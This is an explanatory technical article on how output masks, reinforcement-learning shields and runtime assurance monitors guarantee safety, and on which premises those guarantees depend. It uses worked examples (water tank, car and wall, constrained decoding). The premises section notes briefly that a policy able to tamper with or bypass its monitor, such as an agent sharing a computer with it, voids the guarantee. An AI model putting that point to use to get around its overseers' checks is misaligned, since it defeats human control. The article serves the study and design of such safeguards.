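# What output masks, shields and runtime monitors guarantee, and where the errors go

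## How output masks, shields and runtime monitors work

An output mask removes some of an AI system's options at each step. Programmers use masks to keep a language model's text in a fixed format. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers use a related device called a shield to block dangerous actions. Some aircraft and robots carry runtime monitors, which intervene when a pilot or control program is about to take the machine outside its range of safe states. The source of the proposed outputs or actions is called the policy, and it may be a language model, a learned agent, a controller or a human being. All three mechanisms act on what the policy proposes and leave the policy itself unchanged.

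### Masking a language model's tokens

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 entries in commonly used models (Koo, Liu and He 2024, *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*). Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The new token is added to the text, and the process repeats until decoding picks a special token that marks the end.

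This loop doesn't rule out any output. A model trained to write JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, will place brackets and commas correctly nearly every time, but a misplaced bracket always has some probability, so sampling will produce one over enough requests.

Constrained decoding adds a mask to the loop. In Koo and colleagues' description, a program works out which tokens the rule allows next, lowers the scores of all the others so that they cannot be sampled, and then uses the sampled token to update its record of the text's current position in the rule.

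For example, a delivery company might ask a model with a vocabulary of five tokens whether a parcel has arrived. A rule requires the answer to be "true" or "false".

| Token | Model's probability | Allowed by the mask? | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | no | 0 |
| true | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| maybe | 0.15 | no | 0 |
| false | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |
| (end) | 0.05 | no | 0 |

The mask sets "yes", "maybe" and the end token to zero. The two survivors add up to only 0.40, so the program divides each of them by 0.40 to make the total 1 again. In symbols, if p(t) is the model's probability for token t and m(t) is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

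p′(t) = m(t) · p(t) / Z, where Z is the sum of m(t) · p(t) over the whole vocabulary.

Rescaling keeps the proportions among the allowed tokens, so "true" remains three times as likely as "false". *Constrained Decoding* (2026) states the method's one premise, that at least one allowed token must have a probability above zero. Otherwise Z is zero and there is nothing to sample.

The mask changes from step to step. Once the model has written "true", the end token is the only one allowed. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the more realistic example of an opening curly brace, which can begin a JSON object but is no longer valid halfway through a field name. OpenAI's system therefore translates the developer's schema (a description of the output's required fields and their types) into a grammar, and consults the grammar after every token.

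Prompting and further training can make forbidden continuations less likely, but masking removes them entirely. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) centers its account on this difference. OpenAI tested a model it had trained to follow schemas on its own benchmark of complex schemas. The model's output matched the schemas 93% of the time without a mask and 100% of the time with one.

### Shields for agents that act

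In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many rounds of this loop, the agent adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The agent learns what is harmful partly by doing it. For example, a robot receives a low reward for falling down the stairs only after it has fallen.

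In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed adding a shield to this loop. A program computes the shield beforehand from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment responds to actions. The shield can be placed before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it with a safe one if necessary. In both places, the shield is meant to forbid an action only if the action could endanger safety, a goal they call minimum interference.

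*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability that the agent will break the rule after taking that action, assuming it plays as safely as possible from then on. The user sets the highest risk the shield allows. In one of the paper's code samples, the shield calculates risk over the next 15 steps and allows a risk of at most 0.05.

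Suppose a robot stands near a stairwell, and the risks are 0.30 for going forward, 0.02 for turning left, 0 for turning right and 0.01 for waiting. With the threshold at 0.05, a shield in front of the agent limits its choices to turning left, turning right and waiting. A shield behind the agent changes the action only if the agent chooses to go forward, replacing it with a fallback such as braking. The original 2017 design has no such threshold, and its shield excludes every action after which the modeled environment could force a violation.

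Pranger and Könighofer's software passes the list of safe actions to the agent as a row of ones and zeros, the same object as the token mask in the parcel example. Constrained decoding is in effect a shield placed before the choice. A shield in that position requires a policy that can take a mask as an input. A shield placed after the agent does not, which matters when the policy is a finished product or a person.

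### Runtime assurance

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce the general design.

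The loop has three parts. A primary controller, here the pilot, issues a command. A monitor takes that command together with the current state of the machine and checks whether carrying it out would keep the machine safe. If so, the command passes through unaltered. If not, a backup controller replaces or modifies it. Auto GCAS keeps projecting the path that the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and starts the recovery when that path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain. (Some runtime monitors only watch and raise an alarm. The ones that matter for a guarantee are those that also intervene.)

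Designers have two main ways to intervene. The Simplex architecture switches: it pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can vouch for with a simple, trusted one, and hands control to the trusted one when the monitor detects danger. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, and have since applied it to systems built on deep learning. The alternative is to make the smallest safe correction. Here a program searches, in every control cycle, for the command closest to the one that the primary controller wanted, among all commands that keep the machine safe:

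actual command = the safe command u that minimizes ‖u − desired command‖².

A correcting filter and a Simplex system respond differently to an unsafe command. For example, a warehouse cart is rolling toward a shelf, and its planner commands an acceleration of 1.0. The monitor calculates that 0.2 is the most that still leaves room to stop. The correcting filter passes on 0.2, so the cart keeps moving but accelerates less than planned. The Simplex system switches to the backup controller, which might brake at full force. If the planner had commanded 0.1, neither would have intervened.

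*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter that makes the smallest correction must solve an optimization problem in every cycle, and that for some machines nobody can guarantee that the solver will finish in time. Simplex needs only a quick check, which took 0.028 milliseconds on average in the paper's Simplex system for a mobile robot. But if engineers underestimate the region from which the backup controller can recover, Simplex switches to it too early and uses the better controller less than it safely could.

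Sources disagree on which design is jerkier. Hobbs and colleagues associate rapid flickering between commands with switching, and say the correcting filter removes it. Jäger and colleagues list it as a fault of correcting filters, whose constraints can toggle on and off near the edge of the safe region. Either design can probably cause flickering, depending on the implementation.

### Intended, constraint and permitted sets

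Whether an output mask, shield or runtime monitor works depends on how three sets relate. The *intended set* contains the outputs that people would accept. Usually nobody has written it down in full. The *constraint set* contains the outputs or states that the written rule allows. The *permitted set* contains the options that the mechanism lets through at a given step, after looking ahead.

A small example from *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a framework for constraining generated code, shows the difference between the last two. The output must be a sum of odd integers whose total is even, so the constraint set includes 5+7 and excludes 2+2. Suppose the model has written "1+2", and its two most likely next tokens are "+" and "2". The plus sign is outside the permitted set because it would leave 2 as an even term, which no continuation could repair. The digit 2 is in the permitted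 set because the model could go on to write 1+221. The text "1+2" breaks the rule as it stands, but it is viable, meaning that the model can still finish in a way that keeps the rule.

A mechanism is *sound* if it lets through nothing outside the intended set, and *complete* if it blocks nothing inside it. Suppose a theater sells at most ten seats to a customer and has a language model fill in the booking form, with an output mask that requires the "seats" field to hold a whole number. The mask is not sound, because it allows an order for 5,000 seats. It is not complete either, because a customer may want four seats, or six if the front row is free, which any clerk would accept but the field cannot hold. The missing upper limit is realistic, since Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation of this feature for its Claude models, lists numerical minimums and maximums among the things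 a schema cannot enforce. The theater would have to check the limit elsewhere.

Computer scientists often use the same words for a narrower relation between a mechanism and its written rule. For Nagy and colleagues, constrained decoding is sound if every string it produces satisfies the constraint, and complete if it can produce every string that does. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) uses a similar pair, soundness and transparency. Soundness means the monitored system never breaks the rule, and transparency means the monitor leaves valid runs unaltered. Mathematicians can prove things about this narrower relation because both the mechanism and the rule are written down. But a mask can be sound and complete in this sense and still let a system sell someone 5,000 seats, if the written rule allows it.

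Engineers know this gap as the difference between verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements ("Did we build the system right?"), and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs ("Did we build the right system?"), as Hobbs and colleagues put it. Here, verification compares what the mechanism lets through with the constraint set, and validation compares the constraint set with the intended set.

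Anthropic's documentation also describes a failure of verification. Where a schema lists "Conversation topic 3" as an allowed value, the model may return "Conversation Topic 3", with a capital T that the schema does not allow. A better mask would fix this error but not the missing upper limit on seats. Shields and runtime monitors require an additional check that their model of the environment matches the real environment, because they use that model to compute their permitted sets.

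### Two views of the same guarantee

One view of all this is that the mask gives safety whatever the policy does. Hobbs and colleagues state it for runtime assurance: if the mechanism's output is always verifiably safe, the whole system stays safe for all time, no matter which primary controller sits inside it. This has a practical payoff. Nobody knows how to prove much about a large neural network, but engineers can prove things about a short rule and a simple backup, and the proof does not get harder when the network grows or need repeating when someone retrains it. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same case for shields, whose protection holds from the first day of training, however slowly the agent learns. (Hobbs and colleagues do add that runtime assurance should not replace having some confidence in the primary controller.)

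The opposing view is that the mask turns the policy's errors into errors of the rule. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes constrained generation as a component that "controls form but not content". OpenAI similarly warned its customers that a model can get a step of a calculation wrong inside valid JSON. In the parcel example, if the parcel is still at the depot, the mask guarantees a well-formed answer, but there is still a 75% chance that the answer is false. The physical cases have a similar problem, since Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from the model of it. On this view, someone has to foresee each kind of failure and write it into the rule, and the mechanism lets through any kind that person leaves out.

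In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) had language models write calls to four online services, including Slack and Google Calendar, with a mask built from each service's published specification. The mask eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments. It also raised the share of fully correct calls by an average of 143% or 209%, depending on how much of the code the models were given. But the specification only lists the calls that a service accepts, so a model can still pick a legal call that does something other than what the user asked.

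The two views share the same mathematics but differ on how often a written rule, and the model of the world behind it, will match what people want, and on whether a mistake is easier to find and fix in a rule than in a policy.

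## Why a permitted step must leave a permitted way to finish

Output masks, shields and runtime monitors all have to check more than the current step. Some states satisfy the rule now but leave no way to satisfy it later, and a filter that checks each step by itself will let a system enter one.

### A car and a wall

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car driving straight toward a wall. The controller can set the acceleration anywhere between −1 and 1, where −1 is full braking, and the only rule is that the car must not hit the wall. The example has no units, so we assume meters and seconds.

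Suppose the car is d meters from the wall and moving at speed v. Under full braking it loses one meter per second of speed every second, so it takes v seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels v²/2 meters. It stops in time if

v²/2 ≤ d, which is the same as v ≤ √(2d).

Two meters from the wall, the highest safe speed is 2 meters per second. A car going 3 meters per second at that distance has broken no rule, because it hasn't touched the wall. But it needs 4.5 meters to stop. Even if the controller brakes at full force immediately, the car will hit the wall about three quarters of a second later at 2.2 meters per second.

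Hobbs and colleagues call such positions inevitable collision states. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, so these states belong to the constraint set, but they are not viable because no available command can prevent the crash. The viability kernel is the set of all viable states. In another of their examples, an aircraft must stay at least 30 meters from the leader of its formation. It can be slightly farther away than that and still be closing too fast to turn aside.

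A monitor for the car therefore has to enforce the speed limit √(2d), which the car can reach well before it reaches the wall. When the car is two meters away at a speed of 1, the monitor can allow any command for the moment. At the same distance and a speed of 2, it can allow only full braking. After one second of full braking, the car is half a meter from the wall at a speed of 1, which is the limit at that distance. After another second, it stops at the wall.

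For the car, a formula gives the limit. For complicated machines, such a formula is hard to find, and the ones engineers find may cover far less than the full set of viable states. The alternative is to simulate the backup maneuver from the current state, as Auto GCAS does, and check that the machine obeys the rule throughout and ends in a condition it can safely maintain. A ground vehicle can stop, while an airplane, which can't stop in the air, might end its maneuver in a circle that it can keep flying.

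The answer then depends on the backup maneuver. If the car's backup controller braked at only half force, the limit at two meters would be about 1.4, and the monitor would intervene earlier than necessary for a car with good brakes.

### The water-tank shield

The car is an easy case because the wall doesn't move. Alshiekh and colleagues work through an example in which the environment changes too. An agent learns to run a 100-liter hot-water tank cheaply by opening and closing the inflow valve. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 liters flow in every second. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out every second, and the agent can't control how much. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new setting for at least three seconds.

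The shield computed from these rules forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 liters flow in each second and none flow out, so the level rises by 6. The level must stay below 100, which in whole liters means at most 99, so the agent can safely open the valve only when the level is at or below 99 − 6 = 93.

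| Level when the valve opens | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 |
| 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 |

Opening the valve at 94 breaks no rule, and neither does a level of 96 or 98. But at 98, with one second still to go, the agent has no good option. Leaving the valve open may fill the tank to 100, and closing it breaks the three-second rule.

The lower limit works the same way. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, and up to 3 liters may flow out in that time. The lowest acceptable level is 1, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

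The agent's permitted actions depend on the state of the valve as well as the water level. At a level of 95, the shield won't let the agent open a closed valve, but a valve that has already been open for three seconds can stay open a little longer because the agent can close it at any time. These limits assume that the inflow never exceeds 2 liters a second.

### Safety games and winning regions

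A person can work out such limits by hand for a tank with one valve. For anything larger, a program finds them by treating the problem as a game between the system, which chooses the actions, and the environment, which chooses everything the model leaves open, in this case the exact inflow and outflow. The system wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. Because the environment plays as an opponent, a winning strategy has to keep the tank safe for every inflow and outflow the model allows.

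Each state of the game has to record everything the rule depends on: the water level, the valve's setting and how long the valve has been in it. Alshiekh and colleagues get these states by combining two automata, which are diagrams of states and the moves between them. One automaton tracks the rule and the other describes the tank. The combined game has 602 states, one of which stands for every violation of the rule. Another, which they call the paradise state, stands for every case in which the tank does something the model rules out. The system automatically wins there, since a shield only has to work when the tank behaves as the model allows.

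The program then works backward from the violations. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the procedure:

1. Mark all the unsafe states.
2. Find every unmarked state in which, whatever the system does, the environment has a response that leads to a marked state. Mark those states as dangerous.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing new.

At the top of the tank, the program first marks a level of 100. The first round adds the states in which the level is 98 or 99 and the valve must stay open for at least another second. The second round adds the states in which the level is 96 or 97 and the valve must stay open for two more seconds. The third round adds nothing, because at 94 with the valve closed, the agent can leave it closed.

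The states that remain unmarked are the winning region. In each of them, the shield permits exactly the actions that lead to another state in the region whatever the environment does next. When the level is 94 and the valve is closed, opening it could lead to a level of 96 with two seconds to go, which is a marked state. So the shield removes "open" and leaves "stay closed".

This construction also explains why a shield can always allow at least one action. Every winning state has an action that stays inside the region, since otherwise the program would have marked the state. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that, for every action the shield removes, some environment that fits the model could turn that action into a violation. A shield built on the same model that allowed more actions would therefore lose the guarantee.

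The search takes time proportional to the size of the game, but games get large quickly. According to the review, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

### The same test on text

For a language model, the counterpart of a dangerous state is a piece of text that no ending can make valid. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the allowed tokens in one line. If x is the text so far, then

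allowed(x) = all tokens v for which there is some y such that x followed by v followed by y is valid.

Here y is whatever comes afterward, possibly nothing.

Ordinary grammar and type checkers don't show whether a half-written program can still be completed correctly. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that they check finished programs, so they can reject a partial program that is fine so far. Nagy and colleagues give the example of "1 + myString", which adds a number to a piece of text. A checker would probably flag it as an error, but the model may be about to write "1 + myString.length", which adds two numbers.

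With the right test, decoding can't get stuck, for much the same reason that the shield can't. At the start, the empty text has a valid ending. Whenever the current text has one, either the text is already valid and the model may stop, or the next character of that ending is available as a token, because vocabularies include all the common single characters. But the test only keeps a valid ending possible. In the earlier example of a sum of odd integers, the model can still write "1+2" and then add digits forever.

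### Tokens that straddle symbols

One difficulty in computing the test is that tokens and grammars divide text differently. A grammar is written in symbols such as names, operators and quoted strings, while a model's tokens are based on statistics about which characters often occur together. In Koo and colleagues' example, the function call foo(x="bar"), a single token may contain x=", which is a variable name, an equals sign and the start of a quoted string. Engineers could restrict the model to tokens that line up with the grammar, but that can make its output worse.

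Tokens can also stop in the middle of a symbol. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the model has written "bv", which could still become the operator bvand, bvlshr or bvor. The parser, which tracks the grammar, advances only when a symbol is complete, so "bv" does not change its state. The mask still has to allow tokens such as "a", "l" and "o" and block "x".

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) shows both difficulties in a toy language with two symbols. B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, and C is an "a" followed by one or more c's. Valid text alternates between the two, starting with B and ending with C. Suppose the vocabulary includes the token "aba".

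At the start of the text, the token "aba" is allowed. It completes a B and begins a new symbol, which can still become a C, though only the token "c" can come next. After "ab", the same token is forbidden, because "ababa" contains two B's in a row. A fixed list of good and bad tokens wouldn't work, because whether a token is allowed depends on how far the text has got inside a symbol and what the grammar allows after it.

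Koo and colleagues solve this by joining two automata, one that spells out each token as characters and one for the rule. The combined automaton reads tokens directly and gives exact answers for rules written as regular expressions or as the kind of grammar that covers most programming languages.

Masking can also be slow, since some vocabularies contain more than 260,000 tokens and a naive program would test every one at every step. Li and colleagues do most of the computation in advance, so that the decoder examines the parser's state only once per step. For programming-language grammars, their method computes masks up to 700 times faster than the previous best. Shortcuts that save computation can introduce mistakes. Li and colleagues note that SynCode, an earlier tool, considers only the first two grammar symbols in each token and so lets some invalid tokens through. Park and colleagues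 found existing tools that blocked valid tokens.

Li and colleagues also make the common simplifying assumption that if the parser has read the text so far without an error, some valid ending exists. This holds only if the grammar has no dead ends. A grammar might mistakenly define a list as an item followed by another list, without saying how a list can end. The parser would then accept item after item, but the text could never be finished. For the simplest parts of their language, such as numbers and quoted strings, Mündler and colleagues remove every state from which no valid ending can be reached. This is the same backward search as in the water tank example, but without an opponent.

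### Types

Grammar is only a small part of what makes a program valid. When Mündler and colleagues had language models write code in the programming language TypeScript, an average of 6% of the compilation errors were grammatical. The other 94% came from types, the rules about which kinds of value can go where.

In one of their examples, a model has written "parseInt(num" partway through a program. The function parseInt needs text, but num is a number. CodeLlama 34B, one of the models they tested, continued with ", 10)", which is grammatical but doesn't compile. Adding ".toString()" would be correct, because it converts the number to text.

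To allow the period after "num", the decoder has to establish that some chain of operations leads from a number to text. Mündler and colleagues search for such a chain in a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. The search could go on forever because types can nest without limit, as when a function returns a function that returns another function, so they skip very complicated types. As a result, the mask sometimes blocks valid code, and the method doesn't cover parts of TypeScript.

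A better search would not remove the problem entirely. Nagy and colleagues note that for rules about a program's meaning, no algorithm can always decide whether a partial program has a valid completion. For their own version of type checking, they cite a proof that no test can accept exactly those partial programs that have one. They chose the opposite error from Mündler and colleagues, so their test never blocks a partial program that could be completed, but it accepts some that can't be. A final check rejects any finished program that breaks the rule, and the decoder goes back and tries another path.

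### One player or two

A decoder can undo a step because nobody has acted on the unfinished text, but a car that has driven too close to a wall to avoid hitting it cannot.

A larger difference is who makes the remaining moves. The decoder needs only one valid ending to exist, however unlikely the model is to write it, because nobody else adds to the text. A shield has to be safe against every response that its model of the environment allows. The two tests look like this:

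- **Decoder:** after this token, *there is* a continuation that makes the text valid.
- **Shield:** after this action, *for every* response *there is* a next action, such that *for every* response to that action *there is* another, and so on, without ever reaching an unsafe state.

The decoder's test would be unsafe in the water tank. It would allow the agent to open the valve at 94 because the level could stay there if 1 liter flowed in and 1 liter flowed out every second, but the shield can't assume that will happen.

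By this standard, the car and the wall are a one-player problem, since the wall never does anything. Suppose instead that the car is moving at a speed of 3, two meters behind a truck moving at 2. If the truck keeps its speed, the car can brake for one second and stay safe, losing only half a meter of the gap. If the truck brakes as hard as the car can, the two collide after two seconds, even if the car brakes at full force the whole time. The car's position therefore passes a test that requires only one safe future, but fails a test that requires the car to be able to stay safe whatever the truck does.

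The review of shielding acknowledges that guaranteeing safety against every response may be too cautious, because it treats improbable and likely events alike. In one of its examples, a delivery drone flies among buildings in a southwest wind. From one square of the map, the wind could push the drone into a building after either of the moves considered, so the whole square counts as dangerous, however rare such gusts are. If the model allows the environment to do almost anything, the winning region may be empty, and then there is no shield to compute.

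Researchers have therefore tried weaker opponents. The shields with a risk threshold described earlier treat the environment's moves as random. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a middle position, in which an adversary chooses the probability of each outcome within a set range.

Control engineers have combined the two kinds of test since the 1980s, in a field called supervisory control theory. A supervisor is a program that switches off certain events in a machine or factory. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) lists the standard requirements. The supervisor may never switch off an uncontrollable event, so it must enforce the rules whether or not such events occur. It must also be nonblocking, which means the system can reach a designated end state from every state it can get into. The second condition is closer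 to the decoder's test, since it requires only that a way to finish exists.

Language models that use tools raise the same question, because the model writes only part of the text. It writes a request, such as a database query, and the tool returns the reply. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that checks whether a proposed request, added to the record so far, would break a rule. A typical rule is that a customer-service agent must confirm a customer's identity before looking up an order. Checking the present step is enough for this rule, because an agent whose request is refused can confirm the customer's identity first or do nothing, and neither breaks the rule. In tests on retail and airline tasks, the method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance from 77.4% to 100%.

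Rules that require an agent to finish something are harder to enforce. Suppose a company's policy says that anyone who books a nonrefundable hotel room must also book a flight. Booking the room first breaks no rule, but if the flights are full, the agent can no longer comply.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) treats such tasks as a game in which the agent chooses each request and the environment chooses the result. Its shield blocks requests that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. In the paper's travel example, the agent must check the distance before booking anything, and may not book a flight for a trip of less than 500 kilometers. It also needs a confirmed booking before it finishes, so the shield blocks the command that ends the task until then.

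Anand and colleagues describe the task as a two-player game, but they define a request as safe if the agent can still complete the task in some compliant way afterward. This is closer to the decoder's test than to the water tank's, and it would let the agent book the hotel room first, because a flight might be available. A stricter definition would probably be useless here, since a booking site that rejected every request could stop any agent from finishing.

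## What the guarantee says and what it assumes

Looking ahead in this way lets engineers prove that output masks, shields and runtime monitors can't fail in certain ways. Every such proof depends on premises, so if a mechanism does fail in one of those ways and its proof is correct, at least one premise was false.

### Three theorems and one argument

For constrained decoding, let L be the set of texts that the rule allows. Suppose the decoder allows a token only if some text in L is still reachable after it, and allows the end token only when the text so far is in L. Then every finished text is in L.

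If the real environment never does anything that the model excludes, a shield guarantees that the trace, the full record of what the agent observed and did, satisfies the safety rule at every step.

For runtime assurance, suppose the machine starts in a safe set S, and the mechanism passes on only commands that keep it there. Then

x(t₀) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀,

where x(t) is the machine's state at time t. Hobbs and colleagues call such a set forward invariant.

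The same argument proves all three guarantees. The system starts in a good position, meaning a viable text, a winning state or a point in the safe set. Every option that the mechanism permits leads to another good position, so the system is in a good position after every step. The argument doesn't depend on how the policy chooses, so it applies to a well-trained policy, an untrained one and one that always picks the worst permitted option.

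Testing can't provide this guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation sets stringent requirements for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that a neural network fails no more often than that, engineers would have to fly it for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a single aircraft more than 340,000 years. A proof about the filter requires no flight hours for the network, but the proof's premises still need evidence.

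The guarantee holds for the policy and the filter together. Alshiekh and colleagues consider what an agent learns when a shield replaces its unsafe actions. If the agent credits the reward to the unsafe action it chose, it may keep choosing that action, because the shield always replaces it with a safe one. If the agent receives a punishment instead, its final policy may still include unsafe actions. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

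### A computer-checked proof for a braking car

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, set out a general proof for Simplex systems and verified it in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Three conditions appear in the proof: the safety property S, the monitor's condition M for leaving the primary controller in charge, and a handover condition G. To prove that the system always satisfies S, engineers have to show that:

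1. At the start, S holds, and so does either M or G.
2. While the primary controller runs under the monitor, S keeps holding, and if M fails, G holds.
3. Starting from any state where G holds, the backup controller maintains S for as long as it runs.

In the paper's example, a vehicle must not come within a set distance of a wall. The primary controller is a black box, and the proof assumes only that its acceleration never exceeds a known maximum. While working on the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that they also needed a limit on the time between the monitor's checks.

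The earlier car example shows why. The car can accelerate or brake at 1 meter per second squared, and two meters from the wall its highest safe speed is 2 meters per second. Suppose the monitor checks only every half second and finds the car there at 1.9 meters per second. The car passes, and the controller accelerates as hard as it can. By the next check the car is moving at 2.4 meters per second, less than a meter from the wall, and needs almost three meters to stop. To prevent this, the monitor would have to lower the speed limit at two meters from 2 to about 1.1 meters per second.

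### The premises

The three theorems rest on much the same premises:

1. *The rule expresses what people want.* Otherwise the mechanism enforces the wrong thing, as with the booking form that accepts an order for 5,000 seats.
2. *The environment model covers everything the world can do.* If 3 liters a second can flow into the water tank and the model stops at 2, the shield will let the agent open the valve at 93 liters, and the tank may overflow.
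3. *The observations are true.* If the gauge reads 90 when the level is 96, the shield will also allow the valve to open. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system recognizes an object. Software can distort observations too. In the shielding tool by Pranger and Könighofer, users generally write a function that translates observations into states of the model, and a bug there has the same effect as a broken sensor.
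4. *A permitted option always exists.* Inside the winning region one does, but the system has to start there. If someone switches the shield on when the tank holds 98 liters and the valve has just opened, no action is safe.
5. *Every output that matters passes through the mechanism.* Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), takes a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The program may have many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep in the system, and the monitor must catch them all.
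6. *The policy can't alter the mechanism.* A program that can write to the monitor's memory could erase the record that it has read a file, and then send its message.
7. *The code is correct.* A proof about an algorithm doesn't rule out mistakes in the program that implements it, and some programs use an algorithm that nobody has proved sound. Until their 2026 update, Pranger and Könighofer's tool had no sound method for games that combine chance with an opponent.
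8. *The process finishes within its budget.* A decoder that stops after 20 tokens may stop halfway through a JSON object. The text is viable, but it isn't valid, and the program that receives it can't read it. Monitors have deadlines too: Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, note that a monitor in a real-time system may be unable to finish its computation in time.

Computer security researchers have long required full coverage and protection from tampering. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides, lists both among the features of the "reference monitor", citing work by Anderson from 1972. Because the guarantee depends on these two premises, it holds for any choice the policy makes among the options the mechanism offers, but not for a policy that can get around the mechanism. A language model that only produces token probabilities can't get around its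 mask, because a separate program applies the mask after the model has produced them. An agent that can run commands on the same computer as its monitor might be able to get around the monitor, unless engineers isolate it.

Engineers can prove some of the premises, such as the correctness of an algorithm. But they can't prove that a rule matches what people want, or that a model covers everything the world can do, because nobody has a complete description of either.

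### What happens to a shield when its model is wrong

The correctness proof by Alshiekh and colleagues depends on how their safety game treats a wrong model. As in the water tank example, each state of the game tracks both the rule and the model, and the system wins automatically if the environment does something that the model excludes. So the game counts a state as safe if

the rule is unbroken, *or* the model has already failed.

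The proof takes four steps:

1. The shield starts in the winning region and permits only actions that stay in it, whatever the environment does next.
2. Every state in the winning region is safe in the sense just given.
3. So at every moment, either the rule is unbroken or the model has failed.
4. If the model is right, it never fails, so the rule is never broken.

It follows that the system can break the rule only if the environment has shown the model to be wrong.

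A shield can exist only if the system is counted as winning whenever the environment breaks the model. Otherwise the environment could win any game by doing something the model rules out, such as pouring 50 liters into the tank in a second, and the system's winning region would be empty.

But this choice seems to have the awkward consequence that the shield would stop blocking anything after a mismatch. Alshiekh and colleagues do not state this result, which is a reading of their construction. Once the model has failed, the game is in the "paradise state", where the system has won for good. The shield permits every action that leads to a winning state, and every action from the paradise state does.

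Suppose a fault in the valve lets in 3 liters in one second, raising the level from 50 to 53. The tank is in no danger, but the model allows a rise of at most 2. From then on, a shield that follows the construction exactly would let the agent open the valve at any level, including 98.

Engineers could avoid this fairly easily by using the shield's own record, which shows that the model has failed, to trigger an alarm or a fallback. Pranger and Könighofer's tool works differently. It looks up the permitted actions at each step from the current observation, so one surprise wouldn't switch it off, provided that the next observation corresponds to a state in the model. With either design, though, the theorem still applies only to environments that fit the model.

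### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond a monitor's reach even when all the premises hold. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break the rule. He proved that they can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that something bad never happens. More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it contains a point of no return:

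if a run σ breaks the rule, there is a step i such that the first i steps of σ, followed by anything at all, also break it.

The rule against sending messages after reading a file is a safety property because once a program violates it, nothing the program does later can undo the violation.

A *liveness property* is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as "every customer who pays eventually gets the service". No finite record of events can break this rule, because the service may still come. In a similar example, Schneider shows that a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service. But the monitor can only halt the seller, so it can't prevent the seller from taking the money and stopping.

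Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. In the review of shielding, "the drone eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, while "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property. The same distinction explains why the theorem for constrained decoding covers only finished text. It is a safety property that the finished text is valid, but a liveness property that the model eventually finishes. With a limit of 500 tokens, a mask could in principle also ensure that the model finishes in time, by blocking any token after which the shortest valid ending no longer fits.

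A shield that guarantees liveness also loses its independence from the policy. A shield can stop a drone from draining its battery before it arrives, which keeps arrival possible. But according to the review, concluding that the drone will arrive requires an assumption about the agent, for example that it eventually tries every action the shield allows. Without such an assumption, the shield has to force the agent toward the goal at some point, possibly just before the agent would have gone there by itself.

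A monitor cannot enforce some other rules because they concern more than one run. Whether a program leaks a password through its output depends on what the output would have been with a different password, and a monitor observes only the actual run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as "no output after reading the password", but that also blocks harmless outputs. Schneider notes that the strictest such rule forbids every run.

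### Monitors that edit

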